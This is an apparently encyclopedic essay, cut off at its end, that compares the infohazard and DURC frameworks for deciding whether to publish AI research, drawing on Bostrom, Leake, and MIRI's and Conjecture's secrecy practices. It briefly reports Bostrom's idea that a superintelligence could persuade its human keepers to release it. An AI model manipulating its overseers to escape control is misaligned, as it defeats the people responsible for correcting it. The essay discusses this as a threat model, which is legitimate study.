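# Infohazards and dual-use research of concern: two ways to decide which AI research to publish

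## The decision to publish and the two vocabularies for it

An information hazard, or infohazard, is the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-sciences research that gets special review because someone could directly misapply its results to do serious, broad harm. The word infohazard comes from a philosophy paper, and DURC from American biosecurity policy. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed both terms to argue about their own results that they think may be dangerous to publish.

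The argument starts from a strong presumption in favour of publishing. The sociologist Robert K. Merton counted the open sharing of findings among the basic norms of science, and AI researchers have built much of their routine on it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, lists habits such as public benchmarks, released code and data, and a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that asks authors for the code, data and settings behind a result. Colleagues will therefore expect a reason from a researcher who holds something back.

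### What a researcher can release or hold back

An AI project produces several things that can be published separately: the idea, which the researchers may write up as a paper, the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. Developers often publish some of these and keep the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, points out that most models people call open source are more exactly open-weight. Their developers let anyone download the weights but keep the training code and data to themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which parts the developer makes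 public.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads its weights gets the result almost free, while a reader of the paper describing it learns the method but must still find the money and skill to use it. Released weights also cannot be recalled. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it, share it, and retrain it until its safeguards no longer work.

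The easiest item to overlook is the fact that something works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011) that demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. Imitators then know that a solution exists. A laboratory that announces a result but keeps the method secret still reveals that the result can be achieved.

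Researchers have several options between full release and silence. *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, sets them out for biologists and tells them to consider content, timing and distribution separately. For AI models, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options as six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. The options for biologists and those for AI models correspond fairly well.

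| Choice | For a paper or other findings | For a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publish everything at once | Weights, data and code free to download, with no limits on use |
| Redaction | Publish without certain technical details | Weights free to download, training code and data kept back |
| Delay | Publish once an agreed condition holds | Staged release to larger and larger groups |
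| Restricted access | Share only with selected people who need to know | Use through an application or a programming interface, sometimes for vetted users only |
| Silence | No publication | No outside access |

Restricted access works much better for a model than for a paper. NSABB's members conceded that limiting distribution is not an option for most scientific journals, since anyone who reads a paper has its contents. But people can use a model that stays on the developer's servers, an arrangement the governance researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), structured access lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor users and withdraw the service. Google DeepMind, for example, gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein design system.

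Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research, which apply the same choices to evidence. At the first and most open level, everything is public. At the second, researchers remove dangerous prompts, weights or attack details and log their reason for doing so. At the third, they share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who want to replicate the work or attack it. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists but release it later, when the risk has fallen or a countermeasure is ready. Navaie considers such an announcement safe because the restricted content stays restricted. Bostrom's remark about the bomb gives some reason to doubt this, at least when the surprise is that the result is possible at all.

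### Misuse and acceleration

Researchers may hesitate to publish because of either of two dangers, of which misuse is the more familiar. A malicious person could use a paper or model to make a weapon, break into a computer system or defraud people. The size of this danger depends on uplift, which is how much the information or AI system adds to what that person could already do. Instructions available in any library give little uplift, while a model that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed may give a lot. Measurements of uplift so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe a recent trial in which AI systems without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials, many of them small and run with weaker models, had found little or no effect.

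The other danger is a general acceleration of AI. People who fear it argue that AI systems may become capable enough to operate outside anyone's control, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such systems will behave as their makers intend. They expect that finding out will take time, and capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, leaves less time for that work. On this view, a result that helps engineers build stronger systems sooner can do harm even if everyone who reads it is competent and well-meaning.

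This reasoning depends on its opening premise, which experts dispute. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe. The reasoning also assumes that other people would not have found the same result a few months later, and that safety researchers would use the extra months well. A person can reject any of these assumptions and still worry about misuse.

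Bostrom drew a comparable line in 2011 between information that strengthens an enemy and progress that brings harm no matter who has it, though he admitted that the boundary was somewhat vague. One AI publication can raise both concerns, but it helps to know which one a researcher has in mind because the remedies differ. An author worried about misuse can often remove the detailed method and publish the rest. This may achieve nothing against acceleration, because other laboratories want the general insight. Vetting can keep criminals away from a model, but the skilled researchers who pass it are the people who could use what they learn to speed up the field.

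The best order for a staged release also depends on whether one fears misuse or acceleration. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a technical specialist suggests publishing papers and the general architecture first, then opening a user interface, and releasing the weights last, once the developers better understand the system's safety. This order makes sense for anyone who fears misuse, since the paper is the hardest part for a criminal to exploit, but someone who fears acceleration might well want the paper to come last.

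Safety research can accelerate AI development. Much of it aims to make models reliably do what people ask, which also makes them better products. Bengio and colleagues attribute a large rise in commercial deployment during 2025 to improvements in reliability. More deployment brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on training the next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training, owes much to researchers worried about safety, and it helped turn language models into products for the general public. Research into how neural networks work internally carries a similar risk, because an engineer who learns why a network succeeds may also see how to build a stronger one. Researchers therefore need more than the label "safety" to decide whether to publish a paper, though none of this makes safety research harmful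 on balance.

Defensive work can also aid misuse. A tool that finds software flaws for owners to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder, and Bengio and colleagues warn that well-intentioned research of this kind may make the risks worse.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

People commonly describe such tools as dual use, a phrase with two meanings. The older one covers technologies with both civil and military applications. Nuclear technology is the standard case, since it is used in both power stations and bombs. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the phrase in a similar sense in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*, contrasting peaceful and offensive purposes. He adds that dangerous biology, unlike nuclear weapons, does not require large laboratories.

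In the broader sense, a technology or piece of research is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, even if it is of no military interest. For example, drug researchers took an AI tool meant to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it design more toxic ones. Discoveries that look wholly benign can also be dual use. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that knowing how a common medicine works could help someone alter a germ so that the medicine no longer kills it. They conclude that nobody can clearly separate the biology that serves only harm from the rest.

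The broad sense of "dual use" is now the usual one in debates about AI, and it covers nearly all useful knowledge. Calling a result dual use therefore doesn't help researchers decide whether to publish it. They need a way to identify the dangerous cases, and each of the two borrowed vocabularies provides one.

### A concept and an administrative category

Bostrom coined "information hazard", which appears in a 2009 draft of his 2011 paper. He wanted a vocabulary for risks that people overlook because they assume knowledge is good, and he catalogued many kinds, from weapon designs to film spoilers. He explicitly set aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. The term caught on among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and among rationalists, the community around the web forum LessWrong. Biosecurity researchers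 with ties to those circles also use it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that people reserve "infohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that harms society if widely known, and that term would cover most of the AI results in dispute.

DURC grew out of American worries about bioterrorism after 2001. NSABB helped make the label official, to separate the few experiments that deserve special review from the rest of biology. The label's main users are universities, funding agencies and journals in the life sciences. In July 2026 the White House replaced the federal DURC policy with one centred on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The government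 will no longer fund such work, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office.

To call a result an infohazard is to claim that spreading it could lead to harm. Anyone may make this claim, and it doesn't require any particular action. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. The term also has no agreed harm threshold, the level of likely harm at which someone ought to step in. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, even senior professionals among effective altruists who work on biosecurity may disagree about what counts as an infohazard, which makes it hard for newcomers to learn what they may say.

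DURC was an administrative category. If an experiment fell into it, somebody had to review the work, and the researcher's funding could depend on the outcome. A category with such definite rules can miss hazardous work. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the American rules covered a project only if it involved one of seven kinds of experiment and also used an organism from a government list. They could easily imagine work that met neither condition and still produced hazardous information. Presumably some projects also had to go through review even though they yielded nothing a terrorist could use.

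"Infohazard" is a concept and DURC is a regulation, so comparing how people use them is fairer than faulting the first for having no committee or the second for missing some dangers. If people who speak of infohazards make sound decisions case by case, AI research may not need DURC's formal review. If their decisions vary with who makes them, formal review may be worth the added work, even though it misses some dangers.

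In practice, the contrast between the two vocabularies is already less clear than it is in theory. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses "information hazards" as an ordinary term in a passage on why it is hard to measure how much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons. It briefly defines the term as information that may be harmful to share, and lists it beside legal constraints and international treaties. This differs slightly from Bostrom's definition, in which the hazard was the risk and not the information, but it matches how most people now use the word. A term from a philosophy paper now appears in a report whose advisory panel consists of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

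The official side now uses the term "information hazard" too. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the definition in the July 2026 policy allows for an information hazard contributing to serious harm. Researchers at the policy institute RAND went further in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). They start from Bostrom's definition, observe that almost any information could conceivably do harm, and define a smaller class called "information hazards of concern". For that class they adopt the wording of the government's DURC definition, and they describe the two terms as synonymous. The two definitions set closely matching thresholds for harm, but the RAND framework covers only information, while the DURC definition also covers products and technologies.

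## The infohazard view: information itself can be dangerous

Bostrom limits his definition of an information hazard to true information, leaving out lies and mistakes, whose dangers he thought mostly obvious. He also counts information that has not spread but might, which matters more to researchers. A result can be a hazard before anyone publishes it, because it may leak or its discoverer may be tempted to talk about it.

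The definition doesn't require the harm to outweigh the benefit or specify whose harm counts. Bostrom gives the example of police who learn where a criminal is hiding. If the arrest is justified, the information is a hazard to the criminal but not to society. A researcher who calls a result hazardous should therefore be able to say who is in danger and from what.

The research group Convergence Analysis made a related point in a 2020 guide to the paper. It recommended using "information hazard" when someone has a specific reason to expect harm, even if the result later turns out to be safe, and "potential information hazard" when they merely think danger is worth bearing in mind. Otherwise people could apply the label to all of biology, which would make it useless.

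### How information does harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information reaches people and by the damage it does. He lists six modes of transfer.

| Mode | Where the risk comes from | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal germ, or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | Using a fission reaction to make a bomb |
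| Attention | Interest in something already public | Talk of defending against viral attacks, which points an enemy towards viruses |
| Template | A model for others to copy | A bad role model, or a firm's internal organisation |
| Signaling | What an act reveals about the person behind it | Work on a topic that attracts crackpots, which can damage a serious scholar's reputation |
| Evocation | The manner of presentation | A vivid account that stirs feelings a dry one would not |

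Data, idea and attention hazards matter most in arguments about AI. Cutting details from a paper may deal with a data hazard but does little against an idea hazard. Bostrom thinks a well-prepared developer may need only the idea and can work out the rest. Whether an idea is hazardous therefore depends on who hears it. Unlike most criminals, an AI company with skilled engineers and many computer chips is well prepared in this sense.

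Attention hazards arise because there are countless ways to do harm and an enemy must search for the best one. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they must consider such weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Both Japan and Al-Qaeda started their programmes after learning only that a powerful opponent took the weapons seriously, without needing a technical secret.

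Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can attract attention. An enemy who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, turned it into a bestseller. A laboratory that reveals it is withholding a dangerous method may likewise draw attention to that method.

### Rivals, progress and norms

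Bostrom's second classification, by effect, is much longer, but only a few of its entries are relevant to AI research. An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy learns something and becomes more dangerous. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival, even one without ill will, learns something and gets ahead, as when a job applicant who knows more gets the job.

Bostrom's most useful argument is about a country with a large lead in weapons technology. More research may not make the country safer, because its secrets may leak faster as its lead grows. If it can't keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster won't widen its lead and will only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom suggests that such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning would apply to a leading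 AI company whose methods reach its rivals within months. The company would have a reason to slow its research, whatever it decides about publishing.

A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field leads to harm, no matter who makes the progress. Bostrom's main example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb, but he also includes medical advances that save infants and so may contribute to overpopulation. He stresses that a development can carry this risk and still be well worth pursuing. The worry that AI in general is advancing too fast is a worry about a development hazard.

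The catalogue also has an entry for "artificial intelligence hazard", which covers the danger that a program poses through its own intelligence. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might persuade its human keepers to release it even if it could only exchange text with them. The machine would cause this harm itself, and need not involve anyone who had read a research paper. Bostrom notes that AI can also enter his catalogue as a dangerous technology like any other. A paper that helps people build such a machine sooner is thus a development hazard.

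The last relevant entry is the norm hazard. Some good habits survive only because people expect others to keep them, and true information can upset those expectations. For example, someone who learns that everyone else takes bribes has less reason to refuse one. Open publication in science is also such a habit, and Bostrom returns to it at the end of his paper.

### Bostrom's two opposed responses

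People who cite the paper in favour of secrecy can easily forget that Bostrom declines to draw policy conclusions in its closing discussion. He thinks it is often best to ignore an information hazard, because society may invest too little in knowledge even after counting the hazards, and because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Where some response is needed, he mentions several besides suppression, such as putting less effort into finding certain things out, or supplying the missing facts when a partial account would mislead.

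Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so people with access tend to see danger in publication. Bostrom concludes that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say they need secrecy.

Bostrom ends with two opposing responses and doesn't choose between them. Universities could give up their unconditional commitment to the pursuit of truth and consider which kinds of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede. Scholars would probably favour their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders should take part, and democratic processes might have more say over the direction of research. Alternatively, society could remain committed to free inquiry and accept that some discoveries will do harm, on the grounds that attempts to control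 research are even more dangerous. Bostrom observes that perhaps the strongest reason for this uncompromising position is itself an information hazard. If scientists allow convenient exceptions to truthful reporting, they may weaken the norm of truthfulness.

One response calls for outsiders to take part in deciding what to withhold, and the other rejects such control of research altogether, so neither gives much support to a group of researchers who decide among themselves.

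### Infohazard and exfohazard

Bostrom's definition of an infohazard covers both the ending of a novel and the genetic sequence of smallpox. In July 2022, Yudkowsky proposed keeping the word for information that harms the person who hears it, such as the novel's ending, which that person might pay a penny to avoid hearing. As an example of the other kind, he imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. People had been using "infohazard" for information that harms its hearer, which gave the word strange and mystical overtones, and Yudkowsky didn't want these to affect discussion of ordinary dangerous secrets.

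He had more trouble naming the dangerous secrets. He first preferred "sociohazard". Then a reader suggested "outfohazard", which he liked better but kept changing to "exfohazard" in his head.

A warning is enough to protect people from a spoiler, since anyone who would mind can stop reading, but it doesn't protect the public from an exfohazard. The people who most want that information may be the ones who will do harm with it.

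Several readers nevertheless objected to the change, saying that Bostrom had already defined "infohazard" and that people who worked on biodefence used his definition. The literature supports their claim, since Lewis and colleagues had adopted Bostrom's definition in 2018 and applied it to engineered viruses. In 2020 a blogger had proposed keeping Bostrom's meaning for "infohazard" and using "cognitohazard", a term from online horror fiction, for information that harms the person who knows it.

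Other readers thought the broad definition invited abuse. A leader who has mistreated people could call the facts about it an infohazard. This would be correct by Bostrom's definition, since the facts endanger the leader, but listeners would assume the leader was protecting them.

About six months after the proposal, one reader reported that most people still used "infohazard" in the old way. The new word, "exfohazard," appears mainly in writing on AI safety. The main example of an exfohazard in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) is insights into AI capabilities.

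### The case for keeping AI ideas private

Suppose a team finds a simple change to AI training that makes models much more capable. A company with enough chips could test the idea within weeks of hearing it described in a sentence.

There is some reason to think that such ideas exist and matter a great deal. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, argued that a few compact ideas account for most of the progress in a science. Examples include quantum mechanics and the decision to train very deep neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Working out the consequences of these ideas took far more labour than stating them, but if the commenter is right, a single sentence stating such an idea can be more dangerous than many papers of detail.

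An idea is also harder to take back than a set of model weights, because nobody can delete it from a reader's memory. A researcher who is unsure whether an idea is dangerous therefore has reason to wait, as long as the delay does little harm, because they can still publish it later.

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) makes the fullest case for secrecy. Tamsin Leake co-founded Orthogonal, a research group that works on the theory of intelligent agents. She starts from the premise that building a superintelligence that is safe for humanity is much harder than building just any superintelligence. Far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier problem, but in her view alignment researchers must finish first. She argues that they should therefore ask whether a publication helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

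Leake thinks almost no publication passes this test. Research that makes AI more understandable or more helpful is useful to everyone who builds it, and most of them work on capabilities. She also suspects good alignment researchers already have more of the ideas they need than capabilities researchers do, so they learn less from each new paper. Not publishing would slow alignment too, but she believes alignment would lose less than capabilities would, because it is the harder problem and needs more time for each step to build on the last.

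Leake argues that repeating an idea does harm even when it is already public, because a concept that 87 percent of the relevant people have noticed is more dangerous than one that 85 percent have noticed. In her view, labelling the concept as frightening doesn't help, since the label shows readers which ideas are powerful. This is an extreme form of Bostrom's attention hazard. She has also suggested, while admitting uncertainty, that news of AI's power does more damage by attracting builders than it prevents by scaring people off, because one successful builder could be enough to kill everyone and the frightened people would struggle to stop them all.

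She advises sharing research only in private with trusted alignment researchers. She concedes that no infrastructure for this exists and tells people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. In the comments on her post, she softens this a little by exempting most work on what goals an AI should have, along with decision theory and similar subjects. She explains that many people publish by default and that she wants them to weigh the consequences first.

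Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had taken a more moderate position a year earlier, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He considered interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, some of the best safety research that many people can do step by step. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought that closing it too early would stunt a field that needed to grow. But he expected the field to come across serious capability improvements before it became good enough to matter for safety, and he thought researchers should start keeping their work private before they reached those improvements. They could still share freely within a network of people who had promised not to use the insights to advance capabilities.

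Soares's version is easier to defend because it ties secrecy to evidence of danger. In practice, though, researchers would have to recognise when to stop publishing, and the last papers before then might already point others to the discovery.

### Replies to Leake

Many of the people who answered Leake shared her fear of AI but rejected her conclusion, because they disputed that a shortage of ideas limits AI progress. One commenter wrote that it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities much, and that experienced researchers ignore most new ideas because there are too many of them. Researchers lack knowledge of which ideas work, and they need experiments to find out. Another commenter pointed to the history of deep learning, where ingenious proposals often proved useless and some successful methods worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave.

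Beren Millidge, who has worked in the alignment community, had made a similar complaint in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He had often heard people describe an idea of theirs as extremely infohazardous. When they told him the idea, it turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with very mixed results. People who believe an idea is dangerous have little reason to search the literature for it or test it, so they never find out they were wrong. Millidge reports his own impressions and gives no count, but the mechanism is plausible.

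These replies don't address the important case in which a researcher has tested an idea and found that it works. A paper reporting that result would supply the knowledge that other laboratories lack. Leake's critics mostly accepted that such a result might need to stay private, but they expected safety researchers to produce one rarely, and seldom by accident.

Another commenter argued that secrecy could delay safety research more than it delays dangerous AI, making safety less likely to finish first. The commenter estimated that in 2024, more than ten times as many people were trying directly to improve capabilities as to improve safety. If both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full-time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10 percent, and their safety papers presumably help it less than that. If secrecy halved the speed of safety research,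 safety work would take twice as long, while dangerous AI would arrive at most about 10 percent later.

The halving is only an illustration. More generally, in a race between the two fields, secrecy helps only if it slows capabilities by a larger proportion than it slows safety. Defenders of secrecy reply that averages are misleading here, and they cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety-inspired technique that helped turn language models into popular products. The commenter doubted that this example supported their argument as strongly as they thought. But if progress depends on a few compact ideas, a single unlucky paper could outweigh all the ordinary ones, and we could not tell that by counting researchers.

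Lewis and colleagues, writing about biology, distinguish between two groups of people who might misuse information. If they are few and highly sophisticated, they probably know an easily discovered fact already or soon will, so publishing it does little harm and may help everyone else. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be dangerous, because many of them would never make it alone. The leading AI companies resemble the first group. This weakens the argument from idea hazards, since the developers who can best use a bare idea are also the most likely to think of it themselves. Secrecy about ideas that could accelerate AI therefore makes most sense when the ideas are both powerful and hard to find.

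How much secrecy harms safety research also depends on the kind of work. If a single great insight would solve interpretability, a small closed group might find it. But one person who replied to Soares expected interpretability to improve as other software does, as thousands of users report faults and fix them. On that view, widely used tools for inspecting models would be worth having even if they came with a six-month advance in capabilities.

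Some commenters objected that nobody could apply Leake's rule consistently. One agreed that it was wrong to try to build a general AI while dismissing the danger, but asked about people who make music generators, which bring money and attention into AI without threatening anyone. The commenter also asked whether Alan Turing or Charles Babbage should have kept quiet. A rule against publishing anything that helps capabilities more than alignment has no obvious limit, since working out how to align AI also requires thinking about AI.

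### What the infohazard view leaves to the individual

The dispute with Leake is hard to settle partly because the concept of an information hazard sets no minimum level of harm. Leake accepts this and says that the size of a harmful contribution hardly matters, because many small ones add up. Millidge would accept a claim that an idea is an infohazard only with strong evidence that it meets four conditions. The idea must advance capabilities more than a typical NeurIPS paper does, work on real systems at scale, be largely unknown to machine-learning researchers, and have no value for safety. These conditions would stop most careless claims, but they would also rule out claims about almost everything Soares worries about, since interpretability has obvious value for safety. Testing an idea at scale to prove that it is dangerous also involves doing much of the dangerous work.

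The concept has no list of fields either. Bostrom says that AI may benefit from neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics, so a hazardous result could come from people who have never thought about AI risk. The infohazard view therefore covers dangers that a fixed list would miss, but it gives a neuroscientist no guidance on when to stop and ask whether a result is hazardous.

The infohazard view also leaves open who should judge whether information is too dangerous to publish. Only one of Bostrom's two opposed responses would involve outsiders, and he described no review body for it. Groups such as MIRI and Conjecture have had to write their own rules. Without agreement on who decides, an accusation that information is hazardous can end a discussion before anyone has tested the accusation. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing for effective altruists concerned with biosecurity,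 complain that calling "Info hazard!" shuts down debate because the reasons for the claim might be hazardous too. Millidge adds that people will make the claim too often, because it makes them look brilliant and responsible and nobody can check it.

Finally, the judgement depends on beliefs people disagree about. According to EA Forum's *Information hazard* page, the right way to treat such hazards depends on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and on predictions about what suppression would achieve. For AI, it also depends on how a person thinks AI could lead to disaster and what they think would bring that closer. Someone who expects disaster to follow from one missing insight will see exfohazards in papers that look trivial to someone who expects progress to come from more chips.

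To handle this disagreement, Ruthenis proposes that when a colleague shares something they believe is dangerous, the listener should keep it secret even if the danger seems absurd. Otherwise the ideas that really are dangerous will leak through people who don't believe they are dangerous, or researchers will stop talking to anyone who sees the risk differently. The rule exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. Without this exception, a stranger who declared birds an exfohazard could stop people from ever mentioning birds. A commenter later stated the rule more exactly, saying that someone who would not have learned something before a certain date without being told must keep it secret until that date.

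The rule makes it safer to confide in colleagues who disagree, though it depends on the listener's honest guess about when they would have made the discovery unaided. It doesn't tell the discoverer whether to publish, so they can still rely only on their own model of the risk. If several people make the same discovery, the one who worries least can release it even if the others would keep it secret.

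## How AI safety groups have practised secrecy

An organisation has more control over who publishes than a lone researcher does, because it can make secrecy a condition of the job. Two AI safety groups have publicly explained how they did this. MIRI made most of its research private in 2018, and Conjecture, a London company, published detailed internal rules in 2022.

### MIRI closes its research

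In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI had recently made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was looking for new theoretical foundations for AI that people could understand and steer more easily than today's neural networks. Soares called this work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. He thought it very hard to predict whether such work would also help capabilities. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates an upper and a lower bound for a result instead of a single number, which tells users how large their error might be but doesn't speed up any computer. If MIRI's insights were like that, he thought, it should spread them as widely as possible.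 Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An insight of that kind might lead to more powerful AI five or ten years later, in ways that nobody could foresee. Soares couldn't tell which kind MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication. He conceded that this worry matters less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is close, since new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it.

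His other main argument was that secrecy would help the researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. The new policy let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers only before making it public. The evidence is informal and comes from people who favoured the change, but the argument does not depend on most of the feared ideas being dangerous.

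Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. Few machine-learning researchers used MIRI's theories, and he compared its current work to the laboratory notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. He expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. On balance, though, he predicted that secrecy would speed up the research considerably.

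Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported Soares's view that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause, and there was no similar open project for comparison, so the outcome does not prove that secrecy slowed the work. It also does not support the prediction that secrecy would speed it up. MIRI kept most of its other research closed by default too, and warned readers that its public papers were not representative of the whole.

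### Working under MIRI's rules

Secrecy at MIRI began before the 2018 announcement. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the institute became very secretive after its leaders started to expect AGI sooner, and that many researchers moved to secret projects. Taylor and others were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor was also discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that a serious public conversation about it could bring AGI closer.

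One reader replied that such rules are normal in military and intelligence work, where employees may be unable to discuss a project with others in the same small group or admit that it exists. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule against asking hid only who was working on something secret, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AI. Staff could have said they had a secret project without saying what it was. Another reader had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it saved them from working out what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

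Much of Taylor's essay is about a mental health crisis that she connected with the atmosphere around MIRI. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she says that the blogger Scott Alexander disputed her explanation of its causes and that many readers agreed with him. His objection was about her illness, so it has little bearing on her description of the rule against asking questions.

Soares loosely mentored a later MIRI team, which started in September 2022. One member describes the following year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on LessWrong. Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project's purpose was to absorb the way Soares thought, they struggled to tell his ideas from their own. According to Kwa, having to trace which insights had led to which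 before telling an outsider anything put them off sharing at all.

Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team itself, because the ideas were close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares thought that a good team could manage without them, and that this team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk of sharing them.

Kwa came to think that the whole team had been too cautious. They had feared that their way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work, but they had little evidence for this. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had Kwa heard them sooner. Kwa would have preferred to work in public until the team began to produce impressive results, and only then go private. Soares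 himself recommended something close to this for interpretability research in the same period.

A comment on the dialogue explains the team's caution with a rough calculation. If an inexperienced team has a low chance of a major success, and sharing its ideas has a 15 percent chance of greatly helping capabilities whether or not the team succeeds, the project could easily do more harm than good. But the commenter adds that it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, and the decision could depend on that difference.

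Another member, Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. But he agreed with Kwa that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

MIRI had decided for itself what to withhold. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI counted among its most interesting public research that year, asked alignment researchers to agree on a common policy. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020), a blog post that quotes her proposal, reports that she wanted the policy to settle which results to publish, whom to consult first, and how to handle unpublished results.

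Kosoy thought researchers should publish most results during what she called the midgame, when no single group is likely to reach safe AGI alone and researchers depend on one another. In the endgame, one group might be able to finish the work, and it would have stronger reasons for secrecy. She thought a result that brought AGI sooner could still be worth publishing if it made a good outcome more likely. In her view, researchers should usually avoid starting work they would have to hide, though sometimes the danger becomes clear only later. She also wanted publication policy to cover rare, extreme cases, because those might matter most.

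One commenter argued that the wider machine-learning community should help write any such guidelines, since they would affect its members too. Kosoy disagreed. She wanted rules for her own research and that of other alignment researchers, and she was mostly uninterested in the views of people who didn't share her assumptions about AI risk. The broader AI community was the group she wanted to withhold information from. Her reply is consistent, but it means that people would have no say in whether researchers were justified in keeping results from them. Another reader suggested a more modest first step, a public list of trusted people willing to give confidential advice.

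### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Conjecture wrote the kind of procedure Kosoy had asked for, but only for itself and its collaborators. Its founders, including Connor Leahy, came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that develops AI in the open. When the company started in 2022, a reader on LessWrong asked why it intended to withhold research by default.

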